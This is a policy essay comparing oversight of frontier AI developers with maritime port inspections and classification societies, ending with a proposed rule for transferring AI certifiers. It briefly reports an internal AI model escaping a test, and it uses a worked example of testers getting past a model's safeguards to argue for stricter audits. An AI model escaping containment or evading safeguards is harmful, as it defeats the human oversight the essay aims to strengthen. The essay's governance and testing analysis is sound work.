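Lost sales overstate what the developer would lose by leaving, because it would also save the cost of serving those customers. If it keeps half of each dollar after those costs, leaving the market costs twenty times as much as complying, and the break-even share rises to 1 per cent. A small developer with $100 million in revenue and the same compliance bill would leave any market that brought in less than half its sales. That is a good reason to set thresholds that exempt small companies.

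The same sum, using sales, shows what small countries can do. Suppose each brings in 0.3 per cent of the large developer's revenue.

| Who sets the terms | Sales at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market with 20% of revenue | $2 billion | $50m | Comply |
| One small country | $30m | $50m | Leave |
| Ten small countries, each with its own check | $300m | $500m | Leave all ten |
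| Ten small countries sharing one check | $300m | $50m | Comply |
| One small country that accepts the large market's check | $30m | $2m for paperwork | Comply |

Countries gain a great deal by accepting the same audit, but acting at the same time doesn't help if each insists on its own. The easiest course for a country acting alone is to require whatever a large market already requires, though it then has little say over what those requirements are.

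A developer's third option is to stay and not comply. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for this developer, six times the cost of complying. If the fine were the only penalty, ignoring the rules would save money on average whenever the chance of being fined was below one in six. A year's exclusion from the market would cost $2 billion, so a one in forty chance of it would be enough to deter the developer. Exclusion is therefore the stronger threat, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

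Countries may have less leverage over AI developers than ports have over shipowners. A port that turns away one tanker can usually get its oil from another, but a country that shuts out a leading model may find only a few substitutes, and its own businesses will complain. Developers can also hold back a single model without leaving the market, as they have sometimes done in Europe, and lose only the extra sales that model would have brought. The forty-to-one ratio applies to a company deciding whether to leave for good, so it overstates a government's leverage over any one release.

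### What port officers have that AI inspectors lack

Officers can inspect a ship in port and detain it, but French officials can't do the same to a model that a developer serves to French customers from a data centre in Texas. They can order the developer to stop selling in France. Most companies would then stop buying, because they need contracts and invoices, though individuals could get round a block more easily by disguising their location. An exclusion order would therefore put pressure on the developer by taking away most of its French revenue. It wouldn't remove the danger, because some people might still use the model, and a model can attack computers in a country where nobody sells it.

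A ship's hull changes little from month to month, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards every week, and customers may not notice. An inspection result therefore has to name the version tested. Officials could require developers to record a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. They could also require developers to repeat certain tests after large changes. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write criteria for which changes count as substantial. Inspectors could run some tests through ordinary customer accounts, so that a developer couldn't prepare a special version for them.

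Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest case. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and the lawyers in Constantin's article think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption looks weaker for a model that a company's engineers use every day to write its commercial software, since that use is no longer only research. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this argument by naming internal use.

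A country where a developer sells its models also has some indirect leverage. When European ports decide how often to inspect a ship, they already consider the record of the company that manages it. A government could likewise make permission to sell one model depend on how the developer handles models it doesn't sell. The developer would have more reason to object to these terms, because they would cover its conduct in another country.

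Officials also have to find out that an incident has happened. Port authorities know which ships are due, but when an internal model escapes from a test, only the developer and the victims see it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints. These should help, but they depend on insiders being willing to use them.

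### Too few developers to sample

Port authorities can inspect by risk because they have thousands of ships to compare. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen or two developers, too few for the statistics that work for fleets. Under the Paris formula, a flag with no detentions needs about 50 inspections to reach the white list. The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation at the same level of certainty still gives 42.

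Suppose inspectors examined every frontier developer thoroughly twice a year and never found a serious fault.

| Whose record | Developers covered | Inspections a year | Years to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| A certifier with three clients | 3 | 6 | More than 8 |
| A country with eight frontier developers | 8 | 16 | More than 3 |

The developers would have replaced their models many times before any of these records meant much. One clean year for the certifier would be weak evidence. If its clients' true failure rate were 7 per cent, the Paris MoU's yardstick, they would still have a 65 per cent chance of passing six inspections in a row.

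So a white list of AI jurisdictions or certifiers would mostly reflect luck, and inspectors would have to examine every developer. This is feasible because there are so few. If there were 15, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would provide two or three people for each, and Pour Demain's 160 would provide almost 11. Inspectors would also learn more from recording each weakness, its severity and how quickly the developer fixed it than from a single pass or fail.

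The Commission hasn't taken this approach so far. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the August requests didn't go to every provider, because officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Christoph notes that providers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer questions than those who don't. Ports save a lot of work by treating low-risk ships in a similar way. With 15 developers, this saves very little work, and an error about one of them could matter more than errors about a hundred ships.

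### Certifying countries instead of companies

If every market inspected every developer, the same few companies would face dozens of overlapping inspections. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed checking governments instead. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify a country's oversight system, and the country would supervise its own companies. To be certified, a country would need to write the international standards into its law and be able to enforce them. In one version, the country would license the training of models above a computing threshold, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

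Participating countries would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic form of the scheme, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong form, in which a country must put them into law before the IAIO will certify it.

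The strong form is meant to solve the old problem that each member of an agreement hopes another will punish violators, because punishing them means losing some trade. If certification depends on enforcement, a member that doesn't punish violators risks its own certificate, and members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues concede that if one key country left, others could follow, leaving only the basic form, if anything. The United States, home to most frontier developers outside China, is the obvious candidate for that key country.

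The proposal offers a small country more than a flag state gets from a classification society. The IAIO could monitor companies on the government's behalf, and the developer wouldn't choose the inspector. Countries with frontier developers would do their own inspections, which lowers the risk that foreign officials take technical secrets.

The closest equivalent in shipping is the IMO's audits of member states, which also examine governments, but the IMO can't punish a state that does badly. Trager and colleagues argue that ports do this instead, and quote an IMO warning that the consequences can be "serious and far reaching". However, that warning comes from an IMO page on maritime security, and port officers normally detain a ship for its own defects, not for its flag state's audit. The main link between the audits and port inspections is that the Paris MoU requires a flag state to have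 been audited before its ships can be classed as low-risk, whatever the auditors found.

Aviation is a better precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines. Its audits carry no sanction either, but the US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can keep that country's airlines out of the large US market if it doesn't.

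Trager and colleagues cite two records as encouragement. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a good part of that fall. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of weak jurisdictions. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 to 76 per cent in ten years. That rise shows that countries changed their rules, but it doesn't show that criminals laundered less money, as Trager and colleagues partly acknowledge.

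The greatest risk of having an International AI Organization (IAIO) certify governments is that other countries might treat the certificate as final. A certified government could still go easy on a developer it regarded as a national champion, and the certificate would then shield that developer from scrutiny, as a respected flag can shield a bad ship. In shipping, port officers can also board ships from flags with good records, though they do so less often. An IAIO would need a similar rule, so that countries where a developer sells its products could inspect it even if its home government is certified.

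Nobody has created the IAIO. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, and Britain held one in November 2023. Three years later, the EU is still seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The report says the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make agreement easier. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter from researchers and campaigners asks the EU to back it. A network of government bodies, including American, British, Japanese and European ones, is working on common methods for testing models, which any later certificate would need.

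Governments have separately adopted rules similar to the proposal's two trade conditions. The EU sets terms for selling models in Europe, and a US rule from November restricts who can use advanced chips abroad. Neither depends on whether an international body approves of the developer's home country.

### Cloud and chip suppliers as a second port

A developer that never sells a model still needs computing power to train it. If it rents that power, the data-centre operator can ask for its papers, much as a port asks for a ship's. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, operators couldn't serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. This would cover internal models, which a check at the point of sale would miss. Chip makers are even harder to avoid, because a developer with its own data centres still has to buy chips.

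A cloud operator would make a poor port officer, though, because it earns its money from the customers it would be policing, and some operators also own shares in frontier developers. It is more like a classification society, because the shipowner pays the society to inspect the ship and may press for a quick approval. An operator can reasonably check whether a customer has a licence and how much computing it uses, because officials can compare both with records, but it shouldn't judge whether the customer's model is safe.

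A developer could split its training among several suppliers so that each job was too small to report. Trager and colleagues suggest that reporting by every supplier would help reveal this, and they propose a registry of advanced chips in which each has its own identification number. Ships already have such numbers, which the IMO lists among its measures to strengthen control by flag and port states. A ship keeps its number when an owner changes its name or flag, as the *Erika*'s owners often did. A chip registry would let officials ask where a large cluster had gone and who was using it.

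Controlling access to chips is a weaker check after training. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer could train under supervision and then run the model on unmonitored hardware. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold will miss more models each year.

### Objections

American critics can object that European officials have no business regulating how a company in California tests its software. The usual reply is that the company chose to sell in Europe, as a tanker's owner chooses to enter Rotterdam. That reply works well for the models it sells there but less well for internal models, and it loses some force when the market is too large for the company to seriously consider staying out. A fairer arrangement would let the home regulator run the intrusive tests and share the results,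 while the market country could still run its own tests if it doubted them. This would also limit how many foreign officials see a developer's source code, which could matter to the home government as much as to the company.

Trade law also limits what countries can do. World Trade Organization agreements let a country restrict imports to protect life, health or its essential security, but not as arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on international standards would probably be allowed if they reduced the risks effectively.

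They may be too confident about the milder alternative. A ban on everything from an uncertified country would penalize careful developers along with careless ones. A government could instead inspect companies individually and admit those that pass, as port officers let a sound ship sail under a bad flag. That would be easier to defend at the WTO, but it would put less pressure on the uncertified government. The ban on goods whose supply chains embody AI is even harder to defend because engineers now use AI to help design so many products. A rule limited to models and the services built on them would be more practical.

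Protectionism is the most serious worry, because officials could use safety checks to hold back foreign rivals. The AI Act also binds European developers, and the French company Mistral has signed the code of practice, but most developers under scrutiny are American. China's detentions of Panamanian ships show that governments can misuse inspections even where shared rules exist. Port officers at least enforce conventions that many countries negotiated, whereas frontier AI has no such conventions yet, so each jurisdiction writes the standard it enforces.

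Publishing results would make unfair treatment easier to spot. The Paris MoU publishes its inspection results, whereas the Commission didn't name the companies that received its August requests. Full reports on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but the AI Office could publish which developers it had examined, on what subjects, and whether they had fixed any faults it found.

A home government that thinks its companies have been singled out can also retaliate, as the United States has proposed to do against Spanish-flagged ships. Few small countries could resist such pressure over an AI inspection, which gives them another reason to inspect as a group.

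## How classification societies were brought under common rules

A port officer sees a ship only after a classification society has issued its certificates, so port inspections do little about a society that certifies too easily. The leading societies had their own reason to address this, since any society that was strict alone could lose ships to a lenient one. If they all had to hand over a ship's records and enforce each other's repair orders, they would lose fewer clients by being strict. Around 2001, Lloyd's Register, Norway's DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) were planning a tougher regime than the one the leading societies already shared, according to Lloyd's List (2009).

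Governments also applied pressure. The EU passed its first law on ship inspection organisations in 1994 and tightened it after the *Erika* sank. Societies that could not control their own members risked having officials do it, or losing the statutory work.

### What IACS could and could not do

Classification societies began to cooperate after the 1930 convention on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may be loaded, recommended that they make their strength standards as uniform as possible. RINA hosted a conference of seven societies in 1939, and there was a second conference in 1955. In 1968 seven leading societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS gained consultative status at the IMO a year later, and it is still the only non-governmental observer there that writes and applies its own rules.

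The main product of IACS was the Unified Requirement, a technical minimum that each member writes into its own rules. Members may set stricter rules, and a member whose governing body objects to a requirement can register a reservation if it gives technical reasons. This gave members common minimums in their written rules, but IACS still had no way of knowing whether a surveyor in a distant yard applied them. Nothing stopped an owner from taking a ship to a member that applied them loosely.

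### Auditing the societies

IACS members agreed on a Quality System Certification Scheme at a council meeting in Helsinki in June 1991, according to the association's chronology, IACS (2024). A society must pass the scheme's audits to remain a member. The scheme takes ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and adds requirements specific to classification. IACS's *Statement of Compliance* for ABS shows that the auditors, from the British standards body BSI, also used the IMO's code for recognised organisations and IACS's technical requirements.

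An audit of this kind checks the classification society more than the ship, so it won't find a thin plate. It might find that the society let a surveyor work on tankers without the right training, or that thickness measurements reached head office months late, as they did at RINA in 1998.

At first IACS employed the auditors itself, so its member societies were paying the people who judged them. Independent certification firms took over in 2010. *Trial for an independent assessment of the IACS Quality System Certification Scheme*, a paper by Liberia and the Marshall Islands for the IMO, called this a step-change in independence. It was an improvement, but each society chooses its own audit firm, which creates the same problem as shipowners choosing their own society. IACS tries to limit this problem by setting minimum requirements for the firms, and the European Commission also checks the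 societies itself.

### A transfer, step by step

The rule aimed directly at class-hopping is PR1A. The details below come from IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), which applied to requests from January 2022. IACS revised it again in November 2024.

To move a 17-year-old tanker from society A to society B, its owner signs a request that also authorises B to obtain the ship's status from A.

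| Deadline | Society | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| At once | B | Tell the owner in writing that overdue surveys and repairs come first |
| 2 working days after the owner's request | B | Notify A and send the owner's authorisation |
| 2 working days after B's request | A | List every overdue survey and every repair order, with due dates, and send the latest hull condition report |
| 5 working days after B's request | A | State how much wear it allowed in the ship's steel |
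| 1 month after B's request | A | Open all its survey records, including thickness measurements since the last special survey and anything it holds from transfers after 1 July 2001 |

Society A must also warn B about any recent survey whose report has not yet come in. B may also ask the societies that classed the ship before A for their records, and they have the same duty to provide them.

A repair order, called a condition of class, requires the owner to do certain work by a set date to keep the ship in class. If one is overdue when B asks for the ship's status, B can't issue even an interim certificate until the work is done. B supervises the work if the ship is under 15 years old, and A does if it is older. The owner of the 17-year-old tanker therefore has to satisfy A, the society he is trying to leave.

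If an order is not yet due, B prints it on the interim certificate with A's original due date. The certificate stays valid only if the owner completes the order on time and as A specified. If A reports another overdue order after the transfer, the owner must deal with it at the first port of call or agree to sail straight to a port that can do the work, without trading on the way. Otherwise B withdraws the certificate. An owner also can't easily escape by letting class lapse, because the duties continue for six months after a society withdraws class.

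B must also inspect the ship itself, even if A's records are perfectly up to date. The minimum depends on age.

| Age of ship | Minimum hull survey by the new society |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey and a representative number of ballast tanks |
| 10 to 20 years, most types | The same, plus a representative number of cargo spaces |
| 15 to 20 years, tankers and bulk carriers | A special or intermediate survey, whichever is due next |
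| 20 years and over | A special survey |

An owner who switches societies just before a special survey gains little, because the new society will do one on a 20-year-old ship anyway. For that survey, the new society may reuse the previous society's thickness measurements if they are no more than 15 months old, but it must take some of its own to confirm them.

The rules still leave gaps. B needs A's list of overdue work before it issues the interim certificate, but it only has to review the full survey records before final entry into class. A tanker can therefore be back at sea, with cargo, before anyone at B has read the old corrosion reports. If A doesn't reply within three working days, B may rely on status information from the owner. This stops A from blocking the transfer by not replying, but it means trusting the party with the most reason to hide problems.

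Under these rules, RINA would have received Bureau Veritas's 1997 measurements of the *Erika*'s No. 2 tanks. The measurements might have led RINA's surveyor to the right tanks in 1998, but they wouldn't have made the repair yard test its welds. RINA still wouldn't have received the sister ships' histories, because PR1A covers only the ship being transferred. IACS has a separate procedure for reporting structural failures and warning other members early.

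The societies still compete for each other's ships. Lloyd's Register advertises a transfer as "fast and simple" and "hassle-free". But it also says it checks a ship's casualties, detentions and number of previous transfers, so an owner who has changed society several times should now expect more questions. It says it inspects any ship 15 years or older before going further.

### Leaving the club

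PR1A binds only societies that undergo the IACS audits. A society outside the scheme has no duty to ask a ship's previous society for records, wait for overdue repairs or survey the ship to a set depth. Any flag state may authorise such a society, and quite a few do. An owner who finds one can still switch societies to avoid repairs, as owners did in the 1980s.

Others are now more likely to find out when a ship changes society with unfinished repairs. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), a society recognised by the EU must report every transfer, suspension and withdrawal of class to the European port inspection database within 72 hours, whatever the ship's flag. The report includes overdue surveys and repair orders, so an officer in Rotterdam can see that a tanker left its old society with steel repairs undone, even if the new society never asked. Insurers who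 insist on IACS class may also refuse the ship. But neither check works if the ship avoids European ports and its insurer doesn't require IACS class, and an owner trying to escape a large repair bill may well accept both limits.

### Common Structural Rules

The transfer procedure did not change the differences between the societies' structural rules, so shipyards and owners could still compare societies by how much steel each required.

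The IACS Common Structural Rules apply to double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers contracted for construction on or after 1 April 2006. Members can enter reservations to ordinary Unified Requirements, but not to these rules. The rules set minimums for a hull meant to last 25 years in North Atlantic waves. They also separate the thickness a plate needs for strength from the extra that allows for corrosion, so the plans can show the thickness at which each part needs replacing. When a ship changes class, PR1A requires the owner to give those plans to the new society. If the plans give a renewal thickness of 15 millimetres for an 18-millimetre deck plate, a plate measured at 14.8 millimetres must be replaced under any IACS member.

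Common rules are a stronger remedy than sharing records, because they leave shipowners fewer differences between societies to shop for. They are slow to take effect, though, because they don't apply to tankers ordered before April 2006. Those tankers are now old, and their owners have the most reason to shop. The rules also don't cover container ships, and surveyors still decide where to take thickness measurements beyond the required minimum.

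### Public oversight

Under the IMO's code, flag states are supposed to supervise the societies they authorise, but many lack the staff. The EU does part of this supervision centrally. An EU member may use only societies that the European Commission has recognised, and the Commission reassesses each one at least every two years. It can visit regional offices and inspect ships at random. Societies' contracts must commit shipowners not to oppose Commission inspectors coming on board, whatever flag the ship flies. One aim given in the regulation's preamble is to stop ships "changing class to avoid carrying out necessary repairs".

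If a society falls short, the Commission can order it to fix the problem by a deadline. It can also fine the society up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the regulated work over the past three years. For Bureau Veritas, which had marine revenue of about €320 million in 2009, that would be at most about €16 million. The Commission must withdraw recognition if a society's repeated and serious failures create an unacceptable threat, or if the society obstructs an assessment, doesn't pay a fine, or tries to get an insurer or anyone else to cover one. The Commission adopted the detailed procedure for fines only in July 2014, in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 788/2014*.

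Losing EU recognition would bar a society from statutory work for every EU flag, including Greece and Malta. The threat of withdrawal is serious for a small society but less credible against one of the largest, since thousands of ships would need a new certifier at once. Fines, and the power to limit recognition to certain types or sizes of ship, matter more for the largest societies.

Port states also publish scores for classification societies. The Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) uses the same formula as the flag lists, but with a yardstick (*p*) of 2 per cent instead of 7 and ranking steps (*q*) of one percentage point instead of three. A society needs at least 60 inspections in three years to appear under its own name, and only detentions for which officers held it responsible count against it. Bureau Veritas had 31 such detentions in 12,261 inspections.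 A 2 per cent rate would have meant 245, with limits of 219 and 271 after allowing for chance.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions held against it | Rate | High below | Low above | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 107 | 144 | High |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | 219 | 271 | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NK) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 156 | 200 | High |
| Indian Register | 259 | 4 | 1.5% | 1 | 9 | Medium |
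| Bulgarian Register | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1 | 10 | Low |
| Societies too small to list | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | 2 | 12 | Low |

Across the whole table, the 11 societies in IACS after 2022 had a rate of 0.24 per cent and all the others 2.6 per cent, about ten times as high. Part of that gap must come from the ships, because owners of worn ships have more reason to use a society outside IACS. I would not read the gap as proof that IACS rules cause good surveys, but it is a reason for port officers to look more closely at ships classed outside IACS.

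The Paris MoU's current measure is too generous to separate the large societies. NK's rate is six times that of ABS, yet both are rated "high". From July 2027 the Paris MoU will instead compare each society with the average, and on present figures NK would drop to the middle group. The counting will also change. At present an officer has to decide whether the society was at fault. In future, each serious defect will count against whichever society issued or endorsed the relevant certificate. This removes an awkward judgement and some room for leniency, but it will also penalise societies for damage that happened after a good survey. The smallest societies will no longer be grouped in a joint entry.

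Ships classed by small societies are more common in Asian ports. The Tokyo MOU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* (2025) puts Cosmos Marine Bureau (17 detentions in 452 inspections) and Union Bureau of Shipping (19 in 612) in its low-performance group.

### The competition case

By the 2000s, IACS membership was very valuable because many insurers asked for it. The existing members decided who could join, and each new member would compete with them for clients.

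The European Commission investigated whether IACS had excluded other societies from membership, from its technical working groups and from the background documents that explain its rules. In October 2009 it closed the case without deciding whether IACS had broken the law, and made the association's commitments legally binding. The Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009) states that IACS could be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaking them, without the Commission having to prove any other violation.

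IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* ran for five years and changed the following:

- Applicants had to meet ten published criteria on quality, such as in-house research staff, enough surveyors of their own around the world and independence from shipowners.
- A society that IACS rejected, suspended or expelled could appeal to a board of independent adjudicators.
- Outsiders could join working groups, and use IACS rules in their own rulebooks free of charge.
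- Outsiders could hire the same certification firms to audit them against the IACS quality scheme.

Such cases are hard because one requirement can both protect ships and shield members from competition. Requiring a worldwide staff of surveyors keeps out firms that sell certificates from a rented office, but it also keeps out honest newcomers. In this case the two purposes were fairly easy to tell apart. Refusing membership to a society that surveys badly protects ships, while denying outsiders the reasoning behind a rule on ship structure protects only the members and probably makes the outsiders' ships worse.

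The Commission let IACS keep its most obvious restriction on competition, which stops members from competing by accepting weaker tanker hulls. I think that was right, because the rules exist to prevent that kind of competition. Lloyd's List reported that an IACS member described the deal as keeping the exclusive club in return for letting outsiders help write the rules. IACS did later admit some smaller national societies, including the Indian, Polish and Croatian registers.

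### When a certificate is wrong

A careless society usually has little to fear from lawsuits. Its contract with the owner normally caps damages, often at a multiple of the fee. When the cruise ship *Sundancer* struck a rock off Canada in 1984, its owner claimed $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 1993, partly because it was so large compared with the fee. The court also held that an owner is responsible for keeping its ship safe and can't rely on a class certificate as a guarantee.

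People without a contract with a classification society have done no better in most courts. In 1986 a surveyor for NK let the *Nicholas H* sail with temporary repairs to a cracked hull, and it sank within days with cargo worth over $6 million. The cargo owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued NK for the rest. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim by four to one, even assuming that the surveyor had been careless.

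The judges reasoned that shipowners and cargo owners already divided the risk under international rules and insured their shares. They thought a claim against the society would upset that bargain and add another layer of insurance. They also feared that societies would become defensive, and perhaps refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. These arguments are persuasive for merchants who can buy insurance and choose a carrier. They are much weaker for a fishing village, which agreed to no bargain, although the international compensation funds cover part of its loss.

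The *Erika* case was the main exception. In January 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA along with Total, the ship's owner and its manager. It found that RINA had renewed the ship's class after an inspection that fell below professional standards, and fined it €375,000. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2010 and ordered the defendants to jointly pay about €200 million in damages. On 25 September 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction and rejected its claim to share Malta's immunity as a state, which RINA had based on having certified the ship on Malta's behalf.

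Less than a month earlier, Spain had lost its New York suit against ABS for roughly $1 billion over the *Prestige*. The trial judge held that ABS owed no duty to a coastal state. The appeals court didn't settle that question, because it found that Spain's evidence could not show that ABS had been reckless. The outcomes differed partly because ABS had classed the *Prestige* all its life, while RINA had just taken on a ship that it had first refused. They also differed because a criminal investigation gathered much of the evidence in France, while Spain had to build its own case.

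European law has since made it somewhat easier to hold classification societies liable. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that RINA could not automatically claim state immunity in a case brought by relatives of the more than 1,000 people who died when a Panamanian-flagged ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006. A 2009 directive also lets EU flag states recover money from a negligent society after paying victims. States may cap the amount, but not below €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. The property minimum is 1% of the €200 million in the *Erika* case.

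### The Russian register

On 11 March 2022 the IACS council expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a founding-era member, for reasons unrelated to ships. Britain, where IACS is based, had imposed sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022) reports that the council decided the membership was "no longer tenable". The charter required a majority of at least 75 per cent for the decision.

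The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping called the decision illegitimate. It said that the chair had proposed it only the day before, that exactly three quarters had agreed in a secret ballot, and that the council had accepted that the register's competence was not in doubt. The register is not a neutral source, but its inspection record supports the point about competence. The Paris MoU (2025) attributed one detention to it in 476 inspections between 2022 and 2024.

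Expulsion did not stop the register from certifying ships, because flag states, not IACS, authorise recognised organisations. Lloyd's List pointed out that for months the register was under EU financial sanctions while still an EU recognised organisation. *The Removal of RMRS from Transport Malta's list of Authorised Classification Societies*, a note from the Maltese law firm GVZH, reports that in October 2022 the EU banned ships certified by the register from its ports and told member states to end their authorisations by early January 2023. Russia and any other willing state outside the EU could keep using it.

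In the next Paris table the register had no detentions, yet its score got worse because 146 inspections were too few to rule out luck.

The EU later withdrew its recognition of the register altogether, and the register sued. On 4 November 2026 the EU's General Court upheld most of the measures, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Court Upholds Restrictive Measures Imposed on Russian Maritime Register* (2026). But the Russian trade site Korabel.ru reported that the court annulled the full withdrawal of recognition as disproportionate, since a temporary suspension would have achieved much the same. The withdrawal stays in force until the appeal deadline passes or any appeal is decided.

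## Which rules for classification societies would work for AI certifiers

The rules for classification societies suit an industry with steel hulls, thousands of ships and records that can move with a ship between societies. Some of these rules would work much better for AI certifiers than others, because AI certifiers would have few clients and their tests are still changing.

| Shipping practice | Verdict for AI | Main change |
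|---|---|---|
| Telling public authorities about every change of society | Transfers | None |
| Transfer procedure | Carries over with changes | The regulator hears why the developer left and settles disputes |
| Common technical rules | Fails for test thresholds, carries over for how certifiers work | A standing board keeps the rules up to date |
| Outside audits of the societies | Carries over with changes | Auditors repeat some of the work as well as checking procedures |
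| Performance lists | Fails as a ranking | The regulator publishes individual failures |
| Insurers' reliance on class | Carries over with changes | The insurer chooses the assessor and pays if it is wrong |
| Owner chooses and pays | Fails | Somebody other than the developer chooses |

### A transfer-of-certifier rule

The IACS transfer procedure, PR1A, stops an owner from leaving a repair order behind by changing societies. A version for AI could require the following:

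1. A developer that wants to change certifiers tells the regulator first and explains why. The old certifier sends the regulator its own account within five working days.
2. In the same five days, the old certifier gives the new one every open finding, the deadline for fixing it, and the tests behind it. This includes work from an unfinished assessment.
3. The new certifier takes over each finding with its original deadline. Only the regulator can drop a finding that the two certifiers dispute, or extend a deadline.
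4. The new certifier's first report is due when the old certifier's next report would have been. If the regulator allows more time, the developer may not release a new model in the meantime.
5. The new certifier may not give a favourable opinion until it has read the whole record and repeated the tests behind each open finding.
6. A certifier that refuses to take on a developer for safety reasons tells the regulator, which informs any certifier the developer approaches later.

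No confidentiality agreement could override these duties.

The fifth point closes a gap in PR1A, which lets a ship sail on an interim certificate before the new society has read the old survey records. The regulator also has a larger role than a flag state does. AI test results are easier to dispute than the thickness of a steel plate, so the regulator needs both sides' reasons for the split. Under PR1A, the old society supervises overdue repairs on ships of 15 years or more. A dismissed AI certifier should not get a similar veto, because it might hold a grudge and its judgement would be hard to check.

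The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has some of what the rule needs. The Under Secretary could order an assessment to check whether a developer had carried out recommended fixes. Assessment reports would be exempt from public-records requests, so passing on a finding wouldn't make the developer's secrets public. But a new IVO could demand records only from the developer, which has the most reason to leave something out.

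#### A developer leaves a certifier that refused it

Suppose certifier A tests whether a new model will help an attacker break into a company's network, and its testers get past the safeguards in 10 of 200 attempts. In January, A reports that the safeguards are inadequate and gives the developer until the end of March to fix them. The developer wants to release the model in February. It says A's testers had access that no real attacker would have, dismisses A and hires certifier B.

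Without a transfer rule, B designs its own test. If it makes only 20 attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. B could then truthfully report that it had found no weakness. With 200 attempts, the probability would be less than one in 10,000.

Under the rule, B receives A's test and must repeat it in full. If B's testers also get past the safeguards, the finding and its March deadline stand, and the developer has gained nothing by leaving A. If the developer has repaired the safeguards, the attempts should fail, and B can close the finding with evidence that A would probably accept.

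The difficult case is when B gets the same result as A but agrees with the developer that the test was unrealistic. B can't close the finding alone, so the dispute goes to the regulator, which could order a second assessment or consult outside specialists. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking IVO licences, so their remit would have to be widened to cover these disputes.

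If findings had to follow a developer to its next certifier, the developer could still dismiss a certifier that is slow, careless with secrets or wrong. It would face some delay and have to pay to repeat a few tests. The rule would also help strict certifiers, since clients would have less reason to leave them. It would do little under a voluntary scheme, where a developer could respond to a bad report by having no certifier.

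### Common rules while the tests are changing

Classification societies could agree on common hull rules because engineers already knew much about how steel bends and rusts. Nobody can yet say how many successful attacks in 200 attempts make an AI model too dangerous to release, so a numerical threshold shared by all certifiers would be mostly guesswork.

A fixed audit standard for AI would go out of date quickly. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that in less than a year ChatGPT's underlying model changed and the product began handling images. An audit standard that suited the first version would not have covered the later one. The paper argues that fixed standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and people ignore them, and it proposes a standing board that keeps revising audit methods.

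Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest keeping the goals of an audit stable and letting the methods change. On that approach, certifiers could agree now on how they should work. Common rules could require a certifier to write down its test plan before seeing results, choose its own methods, disclose who pays it, and keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the test. A minimum effort for each kind of test would rule out the 20-attempt assessment above.

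Evaluators have already started writing shared rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which says that payment should not depend on results and that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. But a small group of evaluators could set rules that suit its members, as IACS was suspected of doing. Developers would be worse authors, because they are the ones being examined. A government office has the authority but probably not enough specialists.

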